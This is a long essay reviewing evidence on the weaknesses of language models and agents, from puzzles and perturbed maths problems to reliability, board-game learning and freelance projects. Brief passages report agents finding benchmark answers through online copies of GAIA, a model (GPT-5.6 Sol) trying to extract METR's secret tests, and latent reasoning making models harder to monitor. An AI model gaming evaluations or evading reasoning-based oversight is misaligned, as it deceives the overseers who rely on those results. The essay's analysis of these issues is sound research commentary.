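In the last experiment, the models chose one move at a time from a list of legal moves. None of them solved a puzzle, and every GPT-5 run ended in a loop. Schepanowski and Ling see this as evidence of weak planning, but the setup probably contributed. At each turn the model saw only the board, the legal moves and its previous move, so it had to plan again from the beginning. Returning to an earlier position also counted as a loop, so a model that noticed a bad move and took it back would have failed. The earlier 30% result is therefore better evidence of how well the models plan.

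GPT-5 solved 205 large planning tasks but failed on most 8-puzzles, probably because many planning tasks have a simple strategy that works at any size. In tasks with blocks, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and then built the goal arrangement from the bottom up. Methods for the 8-puzzle are more complicated, and one mistake about where a tile is can make all the later moves illegal. Invalid moves were a main cause of failure in the 8-puzzle study.

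Models have gone from almost no planning ability to matching specialised programs on many planning tasks, but GPT-5 was still clearly weak at keeping exact track of a changing position. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since, so Bowman's warning about outdated evidence applies to this result as much as to the older ones.

### Word problems with changed details

A model that has memorised a maths problem should do worse when someone changes the names and numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by turning 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into templates and generating 50 versions of each. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions, although the difference was negligible for GPT-4o.

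The researchers then added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and other models fell by as much as 65%. People still cite this result as proof that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-examined the first result on 20 of the original models. A model that misunderstands a problem will probably fail most of its fifty versions, so the versions aren't independent tests. The analysis therefore gave each problem template its own difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 models then showed a statistically significant change.

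The new versions also contained larger numbers, contrary to Apple's paper. After adjusting for number size, the drop disappeared in four of the eight remaining models. One small model, phi-2, no longer showed a drop when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. Setting up a problem correctly but multiplying wrongly is a different weakness from the one Apple described.

The other 12 models may still have been affected, since 100 original problems are too few to reliably detect a drop of two or three points. If the 25 models' results had been independent, the probability of 21 or more scoring lower on the new versions by chance would have been about 1 in 2,000. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, and if those were slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would score lower on the new ones. Długosz and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 30 billion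 parameters, none of them recent, and didn't examine the irrelevant clauses.

Other researchers repeated that part of the experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had never released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so they had Opus 4.6 write new ones. Across all 945 usable problems, they found almost the same drop as Apple had. They then had GPT-5.5 check whether each added clause was truly irrelevant. Only 117 problems passed, and on those the models lost two points at most, which could easily be chance.

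One surviving clause mentioned a discount for buying at least 50 anchors, but the order in the problem was smaller. A rejected clause said that officials had later reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point shots as two-pointers. A sensible reader might well change the player's total, which would then not match the answer key.

GPT-4o was in both studies, and its drop disappeared along with the others. Improvements between models can't be the reason, because the model was the same. Much of the original failure therefore seems to have come from ambiguous questions.

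However, the filter may have made the test too easy for the models. It also rejected a clause giving last month's sale price, though most people would know to use the current price. A second AI auditor would have kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, although the drops were close to zero with its selection too. With only 117 problems, the main comparison could also have missed a real drop of a few points.

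Larger changes to a problem still lower scores. *GSM-SEM* (2026) alters what a problem means as well as its names and numbers, and all 14 models in the study, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and models from the GPT-5 series, did significantly worse at its medium setting. Combining several kinds of change lowered scores the most. This is evidence that the weakness hasn't been fully fixed, but a rewritten problem may be harder than the original, so a lower score doesn't prove that the models had memorised anything.

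*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) took the same 100 problems Apple started from and changed them in seven ways, at increasing strengths. The stronger models mostly coped with new wording and formatting. They did badly on questions with no valid answer, especially those with an impossible premise, such as someone eating 15 biscuits from a packet of 12. Their weakness has shifted from handling surface wording to recognising when to abstain. Failing to recognise this also causes many of their false answers about facts.

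### Puzzles that grow until the model fails

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), also from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

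Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks, which take 31 moves. Somewhat above that size, accuracy fell to almost zero for every model, and the same happened on the other puzzles at different sizes. Near the sizes where accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room left for more. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that these models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

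Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus mostly wrote. One of his two main objections was that Apple had scored models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The puzzle can't be solved with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

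The other objection was that long solutions don't fit within a model's output limit. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens can't write out a solution for more than 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen showed that several models could instead write a short program that solves 15 disks. But he ran only a few trials, and programs for the Tower of Hanoi are so common in textbooks that a model could reproduce one from its training data.

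Lawsen acknowledges that the limit also can't explain most of the failures. A solution for 8 disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which is 4% of the limit. He attributes these failures to models deliberately stopping early, and quotes one that cut its answer short to avoid making it too long. In a later version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable crossings and the tests with more than 12 disks. They added that, with 8 disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40, an error that stopping early doesn't explain.

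*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) retested both puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro. To shorten each answer, the study asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. Gemini still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, beginning to fail at 4 disks, often because they moved disks back and forth in legal moves.

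On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in about 200 moves with a boat for four. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, which is enough for at most three pairs. The models Apple tested had mostly failed at that size, so the newer model really was better here. Their failures at larger sizes came from puzzles that were impossible to solve. Gemini did worst on four and five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

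The Tower of Hanoi failure probably has a simpler cause than an inability to reason. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all T moves right with probability p^T. This falls very quickly as the puzzle grows:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accurate per move | 99.5% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 28% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 36% |

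A small, constant error rate can produce what looks like a sudden collapse. Progress is also hard to see, because a new model that makes half as many errors per move can handle only one more disk than its predecessor.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the first moves of a 10-disk puzzle, with the disks relabelled at random so that the models couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, in the pattern expected if small random errors accumulate. Such errors would also explain Apple's finding that the algorithm didn't help, since knowing the right procedure doesn't prevent slips in carrying it out.

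Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 with random sampling turned off, so that it always wrote its most probable next token. It still collapsed, at 8 disks instead of 9. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but not small errors in the model's internal calculations, which can make a wrong move the most probable one.

If small errors are the cause, catching them should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system splits the task into single moves, and several runs of a model vote on each one. For example, if each run were right 99% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of nine runs would be wrong about once in 80 million moves, and the system would solve the whole puzzle about 99% of the time. The result depends on the scaffold as much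 as the model, but voting would not work if the model chose moves no better than chance.

Without such help, long puzzles remain a weakness. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends Apple's approach to nine puzzles and to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It still reports a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi once the solution is too long for a model to keep track of the disks. Length isn't the only factor, though, since GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator in the planning test, longer than the Tower of Hanoi solution for 10 disks.

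### Facts in reverse and answers without written steps

Two other well-known failures show up when a model has to answer from its weights without writing out intermediate steps. The first is the "reversal curse", which Berglund and colleagues described in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as that a certain person composed a certain piece, and the models couldn't then say who had composed the piece. GPT-4 showed the same pattern with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity, given the parent, only 33% of the time.

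Berglund and colleagues noted that models with the reversal curse could still reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so the models could do the logic but had trouble recalling facts they had memorized in the other direction. A search tool gets around this, because a search for either name can find the same web page.

It is hard to tell how much newer models have improved on the reversal curse. The most famous example, Tom Cruise and his mother Mary Lee Pfeiffer, is now useless as a test because so many pages about the curse state the fact in both directions. A fair retest would need newly invented facts or very obscure ones. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) still cites the curse as a fundamental limitation in how models generalise, but doesn't retest it.

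The second failure concerns questions that take several steps, such as which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the number of US states. A model that writes out its reasoning will first give the number of states, 50, and then identify element 50 as tin. A model that must answer immediately has to do both steps internally, which early models could rarely do unless they had seen the combination before.

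Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, retested this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* (2026). GPT-4 answered about 10% of two-step questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% of three-step questions right, and no model did much better than chance on four-step questions. The improvement wasn't steady, since Claude Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5.

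Greenblatt also estimated time horizons for maths problems that models had to answer immediately. For Opus 4.5 the 50% horizon was about 3.5 minutes of human work, and the best models' horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months. METR's figure for the same model, with written reasoning and tools, was 4 hours 49 minutes. The tasks were different, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but most of what a current model can do depends on writing things down.

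The weakness now appears at three or four unwritten reasoning steps instead of two. Further progress would make models harder to monitor, because researchers check for bad behaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning, and a model that can work through more steps without writing them down gives researchers less to read.

### Puzzles designed to be unfamiliar

All the puzzles so far are old, and models' training data includes writing about most of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI tests are designed to avoid this by using new puzzles that need almost no background knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the model is given a few pairs of coloured grids. It must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply that rule to a new grid.

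*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on its puzzles. Eighteen months later, in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Compared with the other weaknesses in this section, this one counts as fixed.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive environments that come without instructions, so a model has to experiment to find out what its actions do and what the goal is. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that at the benchmark's launch in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and no frontier model reached 1%. Eight months later, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

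Both runs used the same weights, so the scaffold accounted for almost 30 points. Astra could evidently handle the environments it failed on the standard setup. The standard setup is fairer for comparing developers, however, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on it, higher than Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

Sceptics can reasonably reply that once a test's format is public, developers can generate thousands of similar puzzles and train on them. A high score may then show skill at ARC puzzles more than an ability to handle anything new. But training on similar puzzles is different from memorising answers, and the jump on ARC-AGI-3 came only months after the foundation completely changed the format. The best check will be how the next models score on the day the next version is released.

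### Searching for the failures that remain

Retests check only for weaknesses that are already known. Huang and colleagues built ProbeLLM to look for new ones. Starting from existing benchmark questions, it uses a language model with web search and a Python interpreter to write new questions and work out the correct answers. When the model being tested fails a question, ProbeLLM tries close variations of it, and at other times it moves on to unexplored topics. It then groups similar failures into clusters, each of which may represent one underlying weakness.

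| Model | Released | Questions failed | Failure clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 75% | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 63% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 36% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 29% | 5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | September 2023 | 81% | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | May 2024 | 78% | 20 |
| Ministral 8B | October 2024 | 74% | 19 |
| Ministral 3 8B | December 2025 | 57% | 16 |

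Huang and colleagues interpret the fall from 16 clusters to 5 as a sign that whole categories of error are disappearing from OpenAI's newer models. The remaining failures are also more specialised. One of GPT-5.2's clusters, which few users will ever run into, concerns hyperfine splitting, a detail of a laboratory technique that measures unpaired electrons.

The number of clusters is weaker evidence than the error rate. Of 400 questions, 100 from each of four benchmarks, GPT-3.5 failed about 300 and GPT-5.2 about 116. GPT-3.5 had 5.3 clusters per hundred failures and GPT-5.2 had 4.3, so most of the drop in clusters reflects the drop in errors. A grouping method that needs several similar failures to form a cluster will find fewer clusters when there are fewer failures.

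The count also depends on which model writes the questions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 70B wrote them, GPT-5.2 had 10 clusters instead of 5, and its error rate rose to 32% and 46% respectively. GPT-5.2 probably wrote the questions in the main comparison, since it was the system's usual question writer, and a model may be bad at thinking of questions it would get wrong. But ProbeLLM also adapts its questions to each model's weak points, so a newer model faces a harder test than its predecessor did, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

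The error rate of Mistral's small models also fell, by 24 points, but their mistakes formed as many clusters at the end as at the start. These models all have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so this comparison is closer to a test of better training alone, which did not clearly reduce the variety of their mistakes.

### A problem that had been open since the 1970s

Puzzles that people find easy reveal little about what models can do at their best. The clearest evidence of that comes from mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Computer scientists had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s.

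The statement compares two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both formulas still add up the same products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. Those minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can find the determinant of a 100-by-100 grid in about a million steps, while the best known methods for the permanent take more than 10³⁰. The proofs establish that no method using only additions and multiplications can close this gap, because the number of operations for the permanent must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

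Nobody had a proof of this for a model to memorise. Both proofs also have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a plausible but wrong argument wouldn't have passed. These proofs make it very hard to defend the strong claim that language models can only repeat patterns from their training text.

A single success doesn't show how often the models fail, since companies usually announce only the problems their models solve. Lean also catches errors in a proof, as voting does in the Tower of Hanoi, so a model can make thousands of mistakes and finish the proof by trying again. The same model might still lose track of the disks in a long puzzle if nothing checked its moves.

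## Consistency, learning from experience and complete jobs

Few jobs have a checker like Lean that catches every wrong step. A person who delegates work to a model usually needs it to get the whole job right, and to do so again the next day. A model's average score can rise a lot before the model is that dependable.

### How small errors add up

Small errors add up in ordinary jobs as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. The table shows how many 20-step jobs a model completes if a single mistake ruins a job and mistakes occur independently.

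| Success per step | Jobs completed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.95% | 99% |

On a test of single steps, a model that scores 95% looks nearly perfect, yet it would fail almost two-thirds of these jobs.

The calculation underestimates how many jobs a model completes if the model can correct its own mistakes. Suppose it gets 90% of steps right on the first attempt, detects 80% of its mistakes and redoes those steps with the same 90% chance of success. Its success rate per step rises to 97.2%, and it completes 57% of the jobs instead of 12%.

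Mistakes are also rarely independent. Suppose half the jobs are easy, with 99% success per step, and half are hard, with 81%. The average is still 90% per step, but the model now completes about 42% of the jobs, nearly all of them easy ones. Correlated errors therefore raise the number of completed jobs for a given average. They also make errors harder to correct, because a model that misinterprets a job will probably do so again on the next attempt, and a second copy of the model acting as a checker may make the same mistake.

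### The same task five times

Two agents (models in a scaffold that lets them take actions) can both succeed 80% of the time on 100 tasks but differ in consistency. One might always complete the same 80 tasks, while the other has an 80% chance on every task. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first completes 80 tasks on all five attempts and the second only about 33. A benchmark that runs each task once would give them about the same score, but the first agent is much more useful because its users can learn which tasks to give it.

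*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. Each model attempted each task five times. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want refunds or booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

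Their measure of outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because its results are all the same.

Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score and found only small improvements over 24 months of releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to nothing on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. These are the results for the least and most accurate of the 15 agents, from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*:

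| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Consistency in the order of actions | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Consistency in cost and time | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Robustness to faults and rewording | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Telling its successes from its failures | 0.57 | 0.54 |

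Whether the overall gain is small depends on how it is measured. A rise from 0.69 to 0.85 closes about half the gap to a perfect score, and robustness had little room to improve. But the most accurate agent was hardly more consistent in how it worked than the least accurate one. Its outcome consistency of 0.85 means that it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on between 16% and 23% of tasks.

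As agents become more accurate, their outcome consistency also has to fall before it can rise. The weakest agent scored 0.80 largely because it failed the same tasks every time. Agents with accuracies between 27% and 72% scored from 0.55 to 0.73, and the four most accurate agents scored from 0.81 to 0.87. The best models may therefore already be past the lowest point, which a trend line through all 15 agents would partly hide.

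The last two rows of the table are more worrying. An agent that always reported 100% confidence and was right 80% of the time would score 0.80 for calibration and 0.50 for telling its successes from its failures. The most accurate agent scored 0.80 and 0.54, so most of its apparent gain in calibration could come from being right more often. Its stated confidence was little help in deciding which results to check. The agent with the highest overall reliability scored much better, at 0.93 and 0.75, despite a lower accuracy of 74.6%.

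The study covers two benchmarks, each with a single scaffold, and its 26 airline tasks are a small sample. The final results replace those from an early version, in which any task with mixed outcomes scored zero for consistency. Princeton fixed that formula and blocked several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, including through online copies of the test.

### Learning a board game

A new employee usually makes fewer mistakes after a few weeks of practice. A chatbot's weights don't normally change while people use it, so it can improve only by carrying information forward, for example in notes. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests this with Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies in training. The test uses only the opening part of the game, which takes a person two to four hours and has 21 objectives.

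At the benchmark's launch in July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs. The models had the rules, could take notes and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. All three scored far below an experienced human, who achieved 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started from a higher level.

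Much of the problem was "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round, and random play loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, so they got about half as many rounds a day as the expert. They also tried few decks, although the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so bad notes were only part of the problem, though a more detailed guide later helped them more.

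In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts at EBR-bench by exploiting one powerful card, according to a report summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The card lets a player bypass much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best human player in Epoch AI's trials had used it too, but the company banned it so that the benchmark would test more than finding one trick. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that frontier models now score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best players. The comparison group was 13 people with varied experience, who could practise for up to 60 paid hours.

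A model can score high without learning anything if it plays well from the start. To check for learning, Epoch AI compares a model's best score in the last two of ten playthroughs with its best score when it gets only two playthroughs. In July the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other frontier models gained two or three.

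That is good evidence that models have begun to learn from repeated play, but how much they learn depends on the scaffold. On long tasks, models have to compress their earlier context into a summary. Changing how often this happened changed GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, which is as much as most models gained from practice. An outside audit in July found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI also stopped running 18 playthroughs because the additional games made little difference, so the learning seems to happen early.

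Models can learn faster when the task is short. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on the ARC-AGI-3 levels it completed. A model can explore one of those levels without having to retain what it learns over hours of play.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an agent can finish work that a client would accept. It contains 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with a paid professional's, and the project counts as automated only if the agent's work is at least as good.

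When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the next three results in the table below, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the last three. The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
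|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% | About 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 21% | About 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

These results aren't directly comparable, because the scaffold changed as well as the models. For GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave the agents up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. The budget per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two, because Fable 5's tokens cost more. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore came from better tools and more computation. Comparisons within Anthropic's table are more reliable, and they show that Fable 5.2 finished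 about twice as many projects as the next-best models.

Even Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on about 141 of the 240 projects. The published examples, which come from the three earlier models, show that work can look finished without being acceptable. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone. Fable 5's version looked good at first, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was untextured and misshapen.

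An automated judge missed many such failures. The Center for AI Safety tuned it to match human verdicts on older models, then tried it on newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, so people would have rejected at least 28 of the 43 projects it passed. Opening and properly inspecting a 3D file takes much the same computer skills as making one, so the judge and the model doing the work can have the same weakness. This is the correlated-error problem again, and it limits how much a second agent's criticism can help. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so it is useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how many clients would be satisfied.

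Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed for a project increased. If independent step errors were the main cause of failure, they should have fallen. The evidence is thin because there were so few successes, but it suggests that the kind of work matters more than its length. Agents finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs a person could do faster, such as transcribing music.

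Results on *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of professional workflows, show a similar gap between doing tasks well and completing them. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard, at 45.9% of 122 tasks. Its score is higher, at 77.4%, presumably because the score includes partial credit.

A high score on freelance projects still wouldn't mean that a model could replace a freelancer. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. In practice, someone often has to find out what the client wants before there is a brief, and deal with any changes the client wants afterwards.

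### Uneven ability within one job

The freelance projects come from many occupations, but AI ability can vary almost as much within a single occupation. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported, by type of task, how often coding agents completed work for the company's researchers without human help. Two of the rates below, for technical questions and for building environments, come from the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

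| Research task | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% |

Suppose a researcher wants an agent to build an environment, launch a training run in it and monitor the run. If the three success rates were independent, the agent would complete all three steps unaided about 8% of the time, even though it is good at monitoring. The researcher could still do the first two steps and leave the monitoring to the agent. Agents can therefore save a lot of work on a job long before they can do all of it.

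The rates are for tasks that researchers chose to delegate between 1 August and 18 October, and some categories may simply contain longer or vaguer requests. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that rates also varied across broader categories, from 69% for communication to 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It adds that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct.

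The success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned, so better models may not account for the whole rise. Requiring no human help also makes a large difference to the success rate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that, in OpenAI's previous report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention.

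### Slower progress or later measurement

Models had been failing at whole jobs for years before anyone scored them on the Remote Labor Index, and EBR-bench is only five months old. Scores rose quickly once these tests existed. The best automation rate went from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, and the benefit of practice at the board game went from nothing to between two and five objectives in about three months. Gains on planning tasks and ARC puzzles were comparably fast. New benchmarks also tend to start with low scores because researchers design them around what current models can't do, which can make a weakness look unusually persistent at first.

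Rabanser and colleagues put old and new models through the same tests, so late measurement can't explain their consistency results. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability, and on GAIA the newer models were no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. Everyday use also gives some support to the view that dependability is improving slowly. Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for faulty tools and impossible requests. At Google, the estimate is about nine minutes.

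Dependable success may also improve as fast as occasional success, but lag behind it. METR's 80% time horizons have doubled about as fast as its 50% horizons over the long run. OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the longer tasks were less than seven months behind. A user who always gives the newest model the hardest work it can sometimes do would see little improvement in reliability, even as last year's hard tasks became routine.

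For learning from experience and complete jobs, the evidence mostly points to late measurement rather than slow progress. The evidence for slow progress is strongest for a model's ability to recognise its own failures. Consistency between runs is harder to judge because the newest model in the Princeton study came out in May 2026, before Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and the other models that produced the recent jumps.

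## What produces the gains and whether it can continue

Developers improve models by training them with more computation, using that computation more efficiently, rewarding correct answers, letting models work longer on each question and giving them better tools. Some of these methods can be extended much further than others, so knowing the source of a gain helps predict whether the next generation will make a similar one.

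### Where the gains come from

The oldest way to improve a model is to train a bigger network on more text. By a common approximation, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten times the computation lets a developer roughly triple both numbers. A bigger network can store more facts and patterns, but each tenfold increase in computation tends to cut prediction errors by only about the same percentage as the last, so steady progress requires exponentially more computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010.

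Better algorithms and data get more out of the same computation. For instance, developers can filter out junk text or design a network so that only part of it runs for each token. In another 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency grows about 2.8 times a year. If training computation also grows 4.5 times a year, the combined effect is like increasing computation about 13 times a year. Both estimates predate reasoning models, and the efficiency figure leaves out gains from reinforcement learning.

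Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works only if the model succeeds occasionally, because otherwise there are no correct answers to reward. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 64 attempts will include at least one success 96% of the time. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, that chance is below 1%. The method is therefore well suited to making an unreliable ability dependable, and the model can then solve slightly harder problems occasionally.

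Using more computation per answer improves results without new training. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. But the user pays for all ten, and somebody has to recognise the correct one. A scaffold can help by running the model's code and returning the error messages, and a change of scaffold raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by almost 30 points.

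### Why code and mathematics gain most

Reinforcement learning, repeated attempts and scaffolds all work better when answers can be checked quickly and reliably. A computer can run a program's tests or check a proof in Lean thousands of times an hour. Nobody can check legal advice that way, which is why Epoch AI warned that the acceleration it found might not extend beyond code and mathematics.

One of Anthropic's internal tests shows how fast a checkable skill can improve. The company asks each new model to make training code run faster and times the result. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so it doesn't mean training became 52 times cheaper.

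Passing a check is also easier than doing work that people want. A research note summarised in METR's *Notes* found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. A fix can work and still be hard to read or maintain, which the tests don't measure. But models have also improved at less clearly defined work. On the hardest and least specified coding tasks Anthropic tracks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. These figures are Anthropic's own and cover only coding.

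How quickly a weakness shrinks probably depends on whether anyone can build a good grader for it. Guessing at obscure facts is easy to grade using questions with known answers, which may be why hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience fell so far in one update. Grading whether a research idea is original or a design suits a client is much harder. Developers can use human experts or other models as graders, but experts are slow and expensive, and reinforcement learning rewards any mistake a grader accepts. Such training could encourage behaviour like GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to extract METR's secret tests, though METR's results don't show what caused those attempts.

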